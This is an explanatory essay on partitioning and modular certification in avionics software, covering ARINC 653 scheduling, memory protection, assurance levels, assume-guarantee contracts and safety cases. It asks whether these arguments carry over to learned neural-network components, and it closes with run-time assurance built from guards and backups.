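# Do partitioning arguments from certified avionics software transfer to learned AI systems?

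## How partitioning works in aircraft computers

Partitioning allows several programs to run on one aircraft computer so that a fault in one cannot disturb the others. Modern airliners depend on it because programs of very unequal importance may share a processor, such as one that helps fly the aircraft and one that only keeps maintenance records. Each program, or application, runs in its own partition, a protected share of the computer's memory, processor time and devices. The shared processor, the core of the operating system and the data bus form the platform, which enforces the separation.

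Certifiers, the officials who decide whether a design is safe enough to fly, accept partitioning as grounds for examining much of the software one part at a time. Partitioning is an obvious precedent for engineers who want to put neural networks and other learned components into safety-critical systems, because they also have a part they cannot fully trust next to parts that must not fail. How far this precedent applies depends on what partitioning does in an aircraft and how much of the safety evidence comes from other sources.

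### From separate computers to shared ones

In the older arrangement, called a federated architecture, each function had its own computer. The autopilot had one, as did flight management (which plans and follows the route), the yaw damper (which suppresses side-to-side swinging) and the cockpit displays. John Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that this arrangement needs no special effort to keep a fault in one function from spreading to others. A faulty program in one computer cannot overwrite another computer's memory or use up its processor time, because the two share almost nothing. They do exchange data, but the receiving function can check what arrives and tolerate a faulty source.

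Under this arrangement, a large airliner of the 1990s could have as many as 50 processors among its major functions, because critical functions ran on several machines at once. Primary flight control used four or more, the autopilot three, and flight management two. A single failed processor could still keep the aircraft on the ground, because a working one that belonged to another function could not replace it.

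Separation also created safety problems. The autothrottle controlled engine thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, but a change in thrust or pitch disturbs what the other system is meant to hold steady. In turbulence, the two systems could work against each other badly enough to worsen both the flight path and the ride. Rushby attributes many of the confusing autopilot modes of the period, and some fatal accidents, to this artificial separation.

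Integrated modular avionics replaced the separate machines with one fault-tolerant platform that runs several functions. The Boeing 787 and the Airbus A380 carried early versions of it. Sharing saves weight, power and maintenance, but it also creates new ways for a fault in one function to affect another. One function may monopolise the processor or the bus, corrupt another's memory, or send commands to another's actuators. The platform has to provide the protection, because a function can do little to defend itself when its defences run on the same compromised machine.

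### What partitioning has to achieve

Rushby's benchmark for that protection, which he calls the gold standard, is an idealised version of the old architecture. A partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and every channel between partitions has its own line.

This gives platform designers a target, but it helps application developers less, because the ideal system does not exist and they cannot test software on it. Engineers at the avionics maker Collins suggested a formulation that avoids this problem, and Rushby adopted it as an alternative. It requires that software in one partition behave the same and run at the same speed whatever the software in another partition does. If this requirement is met, developers can test an application on the real platform with the other partitions empty, or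 running small stand-in programs that supply and accept data. The results remain valid when the real applications, which may be faulty, are added.

The alternative forbids too much if read literally, because applications exchange data on purpose. A partition that supplies altitude readings to the autopilot does affect it, and should. Rushby noted that the formulation needed further work before it could cover partitions that interact. *Partitioning and Protection*, a set of slides by Rushby for developers and certifiers, gives two definitions of protection from the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of aviation regulators. A component is strictly protected from its neighbour if nothing the neighbour does alters the component's operation. The looser definition, safe protection, requires only that the neighbour not alter the component's safety properties. This would allow a small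 delay, for instance, as long as the component still met its deadlines.

Under either definition, partitioning controls only the added risk that comes from sharing a computer, chiefly design or coding errors in one application that spread to another. It does not protect a function from processor failure, which could happen even if the function had its own computer. Replication addresses that risk.

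Partitioning in aircraft computers is both spatial and temporal. Spatial partitioning must stop software in one partition from altering another's code or private data, in memory or in transit, and from commanding another's devices. Temporal partitioning must stop that software from degrading the service another partition gets from shared resources. That service includes the resource's speed and when, how often and how regularly the partition can use it.

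### Memory, registers and time

Spatial partitioning usually relies on the memory management unit, hardware that sits between the processor and the memory. It holds a table of the addresses the running program may read or write, and checks or translates every address the program uses. Many devices appear to software as ordinary memory addresses, so the same table can reserve a sensor or an actuator for one partition.

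Applications must not be able to change the table, so processors have at least two modes. Applications run in user mode, in which the processor will not execute certain instructions, while the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, runs in supervisor mode and manages the table. A mistake in the kernel can undo the separation for every partition, so designers keep it small. If partitions ran on top of a full operating system, with its file system and other services, certifiers would have to trust all of it. With a small kernel, each partition can carry its own copy of the services it needs. A critical application needs very few, while an application in another partition might need something close to a commercial operating system.

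The hardware also has weak points. Radiation can flip a bit in the memory management unit, and one wrong bit in an address table may repeatedly send a partition's accesses to another partition's memory. Some devices write to memory directly, bypassing the unit. Rushby suggests blunt remedies, such as hard-wiring some of a device's address lines so that it can reach only the memory of the partition that manages it.

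Partitions on one processor take turns running, and the kernel has to prevent data left over from one turn from affecting the next. The processor holds the values it is using in small stores called registers. When the kernel suspends a partition, it copies the registers into memory reserved for that partition, then loads the values it saved earlier for the next partition, which continues from where it stopped. The kernel has to include the obscure registers too, such as those that control how the processor rounds fractions, or one application could silently change another's arithmetic. If every partition finishes its task within its turn, the kernel can instead restart each one from a known state, which takes less work because it saves only what the application itself stores.

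ARINC, a publisher of avionics standards, sets out the standard scheme for dividing processor time in its Specification 653, which defines the interface between applications and the operating system. In the 2006 edition, the kernel repeats a fixed schedule called the major time frame for as long as the computer runs. Each partition has one or more windows in the frame, with fixed starting points and lengths. Partitions have no priorities. The system integrator, the company that brings the applications together on the platform, writes the schedule into configuration tables beforehand, and the windows do not change in flight.

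A fixed schedule wastes some processor time. The kernel can instead choose among tasks by priority as events arrive. This handles irregular work better but makes it much harder to guarantee that every task meets its deadline. The Mars Pathfinder mission had communication breakdowns in 1997 because low-priority tasks could delay high-priority ones, a well-known hazard of priority scheduling.

One partition can also take time from another through interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor's attention. If an interrupt arrives during another partition's window, even the few instructions that record it use some of that partition's time. Rushby's solution is to have each partition check its devices during its own window, or to hold the interrupts until then. The cache, a small fast memory for recently used values, can also affect timing. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf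 Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a study for the FAA, describes it as a resource that all partitions share, so one partition's activity can change how quickly the next one runs. Engineers have to allow for this when they calculate worst-case running times, and the problem is greater on multicore processors. On the data bus, the main danger is a processor that transmits continuously and shuts out the rest. A separate device, with its own clock and its own copy of the schedule, can block any transmission outside the permitted slot.

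ARINC cautions that complying with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning, because the specification covers the interface but not the mechanism. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023), in *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*, also write that, for operating systems, the standards call for isolated memory and fixed resources without specifying how to implement them. Evidence of isolation therefore has to come from the particular platform, down to the exact version of the processor.

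### A schedule with three partitions

The Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?*, documentation for a system that runs several operating systems on one machine, gives a small example. Three partitions must run every 5, 6 and 10 milliseconds (ms), and they need at most 1, 2 and 3 ms respectively each time. The major time frame must be a multiple of all three periods, so it is at least 30 ms long. In 30 ms the partitions need 6 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 25 ms of processor time, which leaves 5 ms spare.

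Suppose that the three partitions hold an autopilot, a flight management function and a maintenance log. This schedule gives each of them its full time in every period:

| Partition | Period | Time needed | Windows in each frame (ms from the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 ms | 1 ms | 0–1, 6–7, 10–11, 16–17, 20–21, 26–27 |
| Flight management | 6 ms | 2 ms | 1–3, 7–9, 14–16, 18–20, 24–26 |
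| Maintenance log | 10 ms | 3 ms | 3–6, 11–14, 21–24 |

At 4 ms the maintenance log enters an endless loop. The kernel set a timer before it handed over the processor, and at 6 ms the timer forces the processor back into supervisor mode, whatever the log is doing. The kernel saves the log's registers and loads the autopilot's, and the autopilot runs from 6 to 7 ms as scheduled. When the log's next window opens at 11 ms, it may loop again unless the kernel has restarted it, but it can waste only its own 3 ms.

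If the logging software locked a device that the autopilot needed, it could still block the autopilot after losing the processor. Partitioned systems prevent this by giving each shared device to a management partition, which accepts requests from the other partitions and limits what each can do. Under a fixed schedule, an application that needs a reply from another leaves a request, continues running, and checks for the answer in a later window.

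Now suppose the log miscalculates an address and tries to store a record in the autopilot's memory. The table in force between 3 and 6 ms does not permit writes there, so the memory management unit rejects the attempt and control passes to the kernel. The autopilot's data are unchanged. The kernel then restarts the log or shuts it down, as the integrator specified in advance. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to this type of fault, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

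Neither the timer nor the memory table helps if the log sends flight management a wrong number through a channel that the configuration allows, because the number arrives intact and on time. The receiving application must be able to reject the number or keep working despite it, so its designers have to know what they are assuming about the data it receives.

### Why sharing raises the level of assurance

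Aviation authorities classify failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, and set stricter requirements for software whose failure would have worse effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, distinguishes five classes. DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, matches each class to a design assurance level from A to E. The level determines how rigorously a team must specify, review and test its work.

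| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| D | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
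| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |

The probabilities in the last column apply to failures of aircraft systems, and the FAA uses them only for causes that statistics can describe, such as hardware breakdowns. A programming mistake is present from the first flight, so for software the authorities rely on a disciplined development process instead. The level determines how much discipline they require.

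When each function has its own computer, a function's assurance level depends on what it does. On a shared computer without partitioning, the level also depends on which other functions it could disrupt. Suppose a level D maintenance log and a level A autopilot share such a computer. The log's developers did not check for stray memory writes as thoroughly as level A requires, but one such write could now disable the autopilot. Because a fault in the log could be catastrophic, the log also needs level A assurance.

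The same goes for everything else on the machine. This is expensive and can even reduce safety. Rushby observes that developers leave out helpful extras, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot, when these would need the highest level of assurance. With partitioning, the log can stay at level D, but the partitioning mechanisms must be at least as trustworthy as the most critical application they protect.

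Rushby recommends partitioning even between applications of the same level, because it is easier to show that an application does its job than to show that it does nothing else. A fault that damages a neighbouring application may leave the faulty one running normally, in which case tests of the faulty application alone will miss it.

### One in a billion flight hours

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, the British authorities in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a common total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share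 of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and it depends on round numbers for the accident rate, the share due to systems and the count of failure conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, derive the same figure from the size of the fleet. Regulators want no catastrophic failure of a given kind during the combined lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which is between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about an hour and a half each. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and it treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

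Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is about even. This assumes that all failure rates were equally likely at the start, which makes the chance of surviving a further *t* hours *n*/(*n* + *t*). Ten thousand hours of testing, more than a year of continuous running, would give a chance of about one in 100,000 of surviving another billion hours. Raising that chance to one half would take a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century. These figures hold only if the tests reproduce the conditions of real service and the testers recognise every failure.

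Certification gets round this by having engineers study the requirements, the design and the code until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain. The tests then build on that confidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's illustration, engineers start out 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults. A run of *n* hours without failure then supports an expectation of about 10*n* more. A new type of aircraft might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and each year of safe service would provide evidence for the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this kind of step-by-step reasoning when it rests on tests alone, but accepts it where there is sound prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that even then the earliest users bear the greatest risk.

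Engineers set out this combination of reasoning and evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide a large claim about the system into smaller ones until each can be supported by concrete evidence, such as a test result, an analysis or a code review. One of the smaller claims would be that no other application can alter the autopilot's memory or delay its window, supported by the evidence for the kernel and the hardware.

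### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. It is usually a neural network, which performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic. For example, a network that finds the runway in a camera image takes the brightness of each pixel as input. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by parameters called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The second layer does the same to the results with its own weights, and so on until the last layer estimates the runway's position. Small networks have a few thousand weights, and large language models have many billions.

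Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They usually start as random numbers, and the network's first answers are worthless. A training program then feeds it examples for which the right answer is available and computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For each weight it works out how a slight change would alter the loss, and it moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

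*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss and *η* sets the step size. The program repeats this for thousands or millions of rounds. Developers then measure the network's accuracy on examples held back from training, and in most safety-related uses they freeze the weights before the system goes into service.

The code that carries out a network's arithmetic is short and conventional, and a reviewer can check it like any other program, but the weights can't be checked this way. If an autopilot banks too steeply, an engineer can find the requirement that sets the limit and the lines of code that should have enforced it. There is no such line to find when a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, and the remedy is usually more data and retraining.

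Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand learned components as well as classical assurance requires, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and the inner workings are opaque. Without that understanding, there is no basis for the prior confidence that calculations from test results depend on. A safety case for a system with a learned component therefore needs other support, and the most familiar source is the architecture around the component.

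## The argument for certifying parts separately

Even with partitioning, engineers cannot certify each application without thinking about the others, because an autopilot can still receive wrong data, and two functions can disturb each other through the aircraft they both control. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) works out what else separate certification would require, starting with the most ambitious version and narrowing it until it is workable.

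### Why the general form fails

In the general form, engineers would certify a component and the rest of the aircraft separately, then combine the results. A supplier could prepare the evidence for a part once and sell the part for several aircraft. The plan looks reasonable because engineers already build aircraft from components with defined interfaces and informally reuse arguments from one project to the next.

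Rushby's counterexample is the tyres of Concorde. In normal operation, a tyre affects the aircraft by carrying its weight along the runway and by giving off heat after the wheels retract. Engineers can derive requirements for strength and durability from these effects and test a tyre against them. But a disintegrating tyre can rupture the fuel tanks in the wing, as one did near Paris in July 2000 in an accident that killed 113 people. Designers define interfaces for parts that work, so a list of the interfaces between tyre and aircraft would omit this hazard. The hazard might not exist on another aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine the tyre as part of that aircraft. Because certification has to cover such hazards, Rushby considers the general form infeasible.

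Limiting separate certification to software is not enough to make it work. For example, a program might control a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's exhaust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Whether a command is safe depends on what the reverser would do to the aircraft at that moment, so nobody can judge the program apart from the machinery it controls.

In the more modest version that remains, engineers certify each program within a particular aircraft, but without examining the other programs on the same platform. They study the engine controller using assumptions about the thrust reverser's software, and vice versa. Then they show that each program satisfies what they assumed about it. This can work because, with partitioning, a failed program can harm another only by sending it faulty data or by doing its own job badly.

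### Assumptions about failed components

Computer scientists call this method assume-guarantee reasoning and developed it for verification, which shows that a program works correctly. Certification must also show that nothing goes badly wrong when other things fail, so the assumptions about a component must describe how it behaves after it fails.

Avionics engineers already design this way. The thrust reverser's software may use data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data are intact and recent, and does something safe if they are not. Byzantine fault-tolerant algorithms need no assumptions about what a faulty participant does, though most avionics functions need a few such assumptions. For example, the thrust reverser may depend on the engine not running out of control, but the engine controller's developers have to establish that anyway.

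Partitioning exists because nobody can trust a failed program, yet the method relies on guarantees about failed components. Rushby resolves this apparent contradiction by pointing out that a function has several parts, and a part that still works can meet the guarantee. If the engine controller's software fails, a mechanical backup might control the engine or shut it down safely. The software failure must not disable the backup too, so the parts of a single function also need partitioning from one another. But partitioning alone does not make their failures independent, because two isolated programs can contain the same mistake.

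A component's contract therefore has a normal part and one or more abnormal parts. The component's developers must show that it performs its function safely under every combination of faults the contract covers, and that it always delivers at least one of its guarantees. Rushby's slides *Beyond Integration* describe a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 that shows what can happen when a component misreports its own condition. The aircraft had two fuel computers that compared their health, and the healthier one sent its data to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the comparison selected the one that could not transmit. Further backups stayed idle because the computers indicated that they had not both failed. The flight from Hong Kong to London had to land in Amsterdam critically low on fuel.

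### Why circular reasoning can be sound

The case for the engine controller depends on the thrust reverser, and vice versa. Circular arguments of this kind can fail. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan’s Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives an example with two variables, *x* and *y*, that both start at 0. Program A waits until *y* is 1 and then sets *x* to 1. Program B waits until *x* is 1 and then sets *y* to 1. If *y* eventually becomes 1, A will eventually set *x* to 1, and the matching claim holds for B. But when the programs run together, each waits for the other forever.

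A ban on circular dependence would rule out real systems. In the Time-Triggered Architecture, a platform for safety-critical control, the computers need an agreed list of working members to synchronise their clocks, and they need synchronised clocks to agree on the list. This is no longer circular once the analysis takes time into account, because the clocks in each round depend on the list from the previous round, which depended on the clocks in the round before that.

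McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, turned this observation into a general rule. If component A is to guarantee *P* and component B is to guarantee *Q*, engineers have to prove two statements:

- If *Q* held at every step before step *t*, then A ensures that *P* holds at step *t*.
- If *P* held at every step before step *t*, then B ensures that *Q* holds at step *t*.

It follows that *P* and *Q* hold at every step. No step comes before step 0, so each component must meet its guarantee there without relying on the other. Since both guarantees hold at step 0, the two statements imply that they hold at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. The two waiting programs do not meet the conditions, because at step 0 neither can ensure by itself that its variable will ever become 1.

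McMillan used the rule to prove that a processor design always finishes its instructions, however many execution units it has, and the proof took about three seconds of computing. Rushby confirmed with proof-checking software that the rule never leads to a false conclusion, though it cannot verify some correct systems. Rushby's proof covers components with a single guarantee each, and he left the mathematics of several graded guarantees, which certification needs, to later work.

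### Stopping a chain of failures

If a fault weakens what the engine controller can guarantee, the thrust reverser may have to weaken its own guarantee, which may weaken the engine controller's further. To prevent this domino effect, Rushby arranges the guarantees in levels. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher levels are weaker guarantees. Engineers grade a component's internal faults on the same scale and then check a condition called controlled failure. If a component's own faults are at level *i*, and all its neighbours meet their guarantees for level *i* or better, the component must also meet its guarantee for level *i* or better.

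Rushby does not work out the levels for the engine controller and the thrust reverser, but for an aircraft in flight they might look like this:

| Level | Engine controller | Thrust reverser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust follows the pilot's setting; speed data are correct and recent | Reverser is locked in flight and ready for landing; position reports are correct |
| 1 | Thrust follows the setting less precisely; speed data may be missing but are never wrong | Reverser is locked and may not open after landing; position reports may be missing but are never wrong |
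| 2 | Engine stays within safe limits or shuts down; speed data may be wrong | A mechanical lock keeps the reverser closed; position reports may be wrong |

The engine's speed sensor now fails, which is a level 1 fault. The engine controller estimates the speed from other measurements, but the estimate is only accurate enough to run the engine, not to share, so the controller stops sending speed data. Without these data, the thrust reverser's software cannot determine when opening the reverser would be safe, so it keeps the reverser locked and stops reporting its position. The engine controller normally uses the position reports to limit thrust while the reverser is moving, but at level 1 the thrust reverser still guarantees that it is locked. No limit is necessary, and the engine continues to run. The failure spreads no further, and the pilot will land without reverse thrust on that engine.

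A small design change would let the failure spread. If the engine controller shut the engine down whenever position reports stopped, a broken sensor would make the aircraft lose the speed data, then the position reports and finally the engine. Engineers could find this flaw without reading any of the thrust reverser's code. They would assume the thrust reverser is at level 1 and see that an engine controller with a level 1 fault drops to level 2, which breaks the condition.

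The levels also keep the analysis manageable. Ten components with three levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of states, but controlled failure requires only one check per component and level, or 30 in all. Rushby warns in another set of slides, *Compositional Certification*, that the number of cases otherwise grows exponentially.

Designers meet the condition with time limits, safe default values and estimates that replace missing measurements. A program may also set a value to zero after reading it, so that it can detect next time whether new data have arrived. Rushby calls many of these techniques folklore and thinks engineers should write some of them down as design principles.

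### Keeping control flow in one direction

Rushby singles out the principle that no component should control another's progress. Suppose the engine controller guarantees only that a buffer will sometimes contain recent speed data. A designer might try to make delivery more reliable by having the thrust reverser acknowledge each message and the engine controller wait for the acknowledgement. If the thrust reverser's software then fails, the engine controller stops because it is waiting for an acknowledgement that never comes.

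Hermann Kopetz, who led the development of the Time-Triggered Architecture, calls an interface elementary if control flows across it in only one direction, and composite if control flows in both. Data may travel both ways across an elementary interface, as long as neither side has to wait for the other. In lecture slides at TU Wien, Puschner (2024) gives an example of an elementary interface in which one component writes to memory that another can read through a separate connection. Puschner's example of a composite interface is a queue of event messages. If the receiver stops emptying the queue, it fills up, and the sender has to wait or lose messages.

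With shared memory, a reader might read a value that the writer has only half replaced. The usual remedy is a lock, but then one side has to wait and the other can delay it. Simpson's four-slot protocol, from 1990, avoids the lock by providing four slots for the value, arranged in two pairs. The reader signals which pair it is using. The writer puts the next value in the other pair, in the slot that does not hold that pair's latest value. Neither side ever waits, and they never use the same slot at the same time.

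### Noninterference

These methods all presuppose isolation. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a study for NASA, looked for a mathematical definition of it in computer security. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had introduced noninterference there to describe systems that keep information from unauthorised users. An application *u* does not interfere with an application *v* if *v* observes the same thing whether or not *u*'s instructions run:

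*O*(⟦*w*⟧, *v*) = *O*(⟦*P*(*w*, *u*)⟧, *v*) for every *w*

Here *w* is a sequence of instructions from all the applications, and ⟦*w*⟧ is the state of the computer after it has executed them. *P*(*w*, *u*) is the same sequence with *u*'s instructions removed, and *O* picks out the part of a state that *v* can observe. If *u* is a maintenance log and *v* an autopilot, the autopilot's data must be the same when the log's instructions are removed from the sequence. The equation has to hold for every possible sequence, including any that a faulty or malicious log could produce, so engineers need not know anything about the log's code.

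Strict noninterference is too strong for avionics because, like the Collins formulation, it rules out deliberate exchanges of data. It also rules out influence through shared devices. Di Vito considered adding exceptions for permitted communication but worried that they would exempt too much. He instead used a comparison like Rushby's gold standard, in which the shared computer may produce only results that separate computers could also produce. Di Vito's model covers memory but not timing, so engineers have to show temporal partitioning by other means.

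Rushby (2011) explains in *Composing Safe Systems?* that isolation alone can guarantee that information does not flow where it should not, which is enough for some security requirements. But safety usually depends on what the components compute together, which their contracts must cover.

### Finding the assumptions

Contracts are hard to write for components that different teams develop separately, because each team has to make assumptions that the other happens to guarantee. Rushby remarks that this takes luck or unusual foresight. One alternative is to finish the design of one component and then work out the weakest assumptions under which it still does its job. Any component connected to it must then guarantee those assumptions.

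Rushby tried this on a self-checking pair, a common arrangement in safety-critical systems. Two identical processors perform the same calculation on the same input, and a checker shuts the pair down if their outputs differ. Rushby had a program search an abstract model of the design for cases in which the pair delivers a wrong result, and added an assumption to rule out each case it found. The search ended after four assumptions. An obvious one was that two faulty processors do not produce the same wrong output. Another concerned the part that distributes the input, which can be as simple as a solder joint between two wires. If it sends a different wrong value to each processor, the two correct calculations may happen to give the same output, and the checker will accept it. Designers can prevent this by having the checker compare the inputs as well.

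This device has few parts, and engineers have used it for decades. Even so, Rushby thinks the usual way of analysing such designs, which replaces the unspecified calculation with a simple one such as adding 1, would probably have missed the distribution fault. A larger component is likely to depend on many more conditions that nobody has written down.

### Safety cases in modules

Engineers who certify components separately also need a way to divide the safety case. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) proposed building it from modules that match the modules of the system. Each safety case module has an interface that lists the claims the module supports, the claims it needs from other modules, the evidence it uses, and its context, meaning the conditions under which its argument holds.

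Two modules fit together if one supports a claim that the other needs and their evidence and context are consistent. An argument that holds between 10 and 20°C does not fit one that holds between 20 and 30°C, even if both are correct. Engineers record the match in a contract, so that if they later replace a module, they can check whether the contract still holds. Kelly admits that consistency is much easier to demand than to check, because the modules may describe the same system with different models. Undeclared context can also be disastrous, as in 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because software reused from Ariane 4 received a horizontal speed value outside the range its developers had assumed.

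Kelly then considers how changes would affect a simple safety case with one module for the whole system, one each for applications A and B, and one for the interaction between them. If developers rewrite A but preserve its contract, only A's module needs revision. If A now interacts with B in a new way, engineers must revisit the interaction module too, but B's module can stay unchanged as long as the interaction module still supports the same claims. A change to the platform's memory management could open new paths between applications and invalidate all four modules. Kelly therefore separates arguments about the platform, which engineers should ideally have to make only once, from arguments about particular applications.

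These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how to judge a design but not how often real changes stay within one module. Kelly also does not expect the modules for a system's parts to establish that the whole system is safe. Combined effects need their own arguments, and how far engineers can reason about the parts separately depends on how independent the parts are.

### The four premises

Taken together, these works make the case for separate certification depend on four premises:

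- Isolation means that one component can affect another only through declared interfaces, whatever it does. It comes from Rushby's use of partitioning, and Di Vito gives it a mathematical form.
- The contracts premise requires that engineers can state what each component assumes and guarantees, in normal operation and after failures, and can show that the contract holds. Its source is Rushby's extension of assume-guarantee reasoning to failed components.
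- Under independent failure, failures that would be catastrophic together do not share a cause. Rushby relies on this when a backup is to deliver a guarantee after the main software has failed, and the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures depends on it too.
- Local change means that changing one component leaves the evidence for the others valid. It is the purpose of Kelly's modules, and Rushby credits partitioning with a similar property, that adding a component preserves what was already true of the rest.

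Isolation supports the other three premises but does not guarantee them. A well-isolated component may still lack a verifiable contract, or may contain the same error as its backup. Rushby was cautious even about conventional software, writing in 2011 that engineers could not yet generally guarantee a system's critical properties from those of its components.

### How far certifiers have gone

Aviation authorities have adopted only part of this argument. The FAA certifies complete aircraft, engines and propellers. Rushby notes that the first certification always covers the whole system, and that the authorities reserve the right to look inside any component. Within those limits, they let manufacturers reuse some of the evidence.

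The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), advisory circular AC 20-148, applies to software such as operating systems and communication protocols that developers want to use in several products. For each objective in the software guidelines, the developer can seek full, partial or no credit, and must document the assumptions behind the claim. The company that integrates the component must confirm that those assumptions hold and complete the remaining work, which usually includes timing and memory analysis, tests with the other software and hardware, and partitioning checks. If the FAA accepts the component, it issues an acceptance letter after approving the first product that uses the component. Others can then use the unchanged component within the letter's limits, and the FAA does not review its data again unless a safety or performance concern arises. The letter does not count as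 approval in any other project.

DO-297, which the standards organisation RTCA published in 2005, goes further by dividing the approval of a shared platform into steps. Certifiers accept the modules first, then the applications, then the integrated system, and finally its installation in the aircraft. Separate tasks cover changes and reuse. This process, called incremental acceptance, relies on the premise of local change. One of its aims is to let manufacturers add new applications without having the existing ones accepted again.

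The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) recognises this process but limits it. The agency issues acceptance letters for modules and applications, but not for an integrated system or its installation, and only as part of a project to certify a particular aircraft or engine. Any change to a component invalidates its letter, and developers who want a new one have to analyse what the change affects. For reusable software, the FAA's list of possible effects includes timing, memory, data flow and the partitioning mechanisms. The evidence for the other components can remain valid, but someone has to check that it does.

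European regulators were initially more reluctant. Aviation Today's *EASA Proposes Improvements to Integrated Modular Avionics Cert Process* (2015) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered such letters unworkable in its system and wanted to tie any credit to a specific aircraft type. EASA's later decision, *Integrated modular avionics*, which followed a 2017 proposal, allows companies to get a function authorised on an already authorised platform, independently of any aircraft. Incremental certification still ends with installing the system on an aircraft.

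## First view: isolate the learned component and guard it

A learned component can run in a partition like any other application. The memory table and the timer work the same way whether a programmer wrote the application or a training program fitted its weights, so a faulty network cannot overwrite the autopilot's data or use up its time. But it can still send a dangerous steering command through a channel the configuration allows. Engineers who take the most conservative approach therefore add a conventional guard, which checks the network's output or the aircraft's behaviour at run time, and a conventional backup, which takes over if the guard detects a problem.

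Bloomfield and Rushby call the thinking behind this design the dependability perspective. In the purest form of this perspective, the safety case does not rely on the learned component at all. The trustworthiness perspective is at the other end of the spectrum. Its supporters try to justify relying on the component itself through careful training, testing and restrictions on its behaviour.

The three classic ways to make a system dependable are to keep faults out, tolerate the faults that remain, and limit the harm when the system fails. Conventional aircraft software relies mainly on keeping faults out. This is not feasible for an opaque network, so Bloomfield and Rushby fall back on tolerating its faults. They compare this with how engineers came to use off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

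In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They argue that making an opaque model trustworthy is intractable, while building a safe system around it is merely difficult. They want regulators to examine the deployed system as well as the model, and to require or encourage partitioning, external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications.

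The strongest argument for this view is that a guard can be far simpler than the component it checks. To keep a drone inside a permitted area, a guard needs the drone's position and velocity and a few equations of motion, however many weights the network has. The guard would also respond in the same way whether the network was steering towards the boundary because of a gap in the training data, a damaged camera or something nobody has thought of.

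Retraining also becomes easier, because the evidence for the guard does not depend on the network's weights. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a slide deck from Collins Aerospace, describes this as an aim of the relevant industry standard. If the FAA accepts the guard and the architecture, a manufacturer could keep improving the learned component without having the whole aircraft recertified. That would satisfy the premise of local change for the part of the system that changes most often.

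### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because the system is checked against its safety requirements as it operates. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and described the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. The design has four parts:

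- The complex controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but engineers cannot fully verify it.
- The guard watches for signs that the system is about to become unsafe.
- The switch determines which controller's commands reach the actuators.
- The backup is a simpler controller that may perform worse but keeps the system safe.

The complex controller can be a human pilot, as in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for fighter aircraft. The guard compares the aircraft's path with the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that this system contains no machine learning, but describes run-time assurance as the most likely way to certify neural network controllers in the near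 term.

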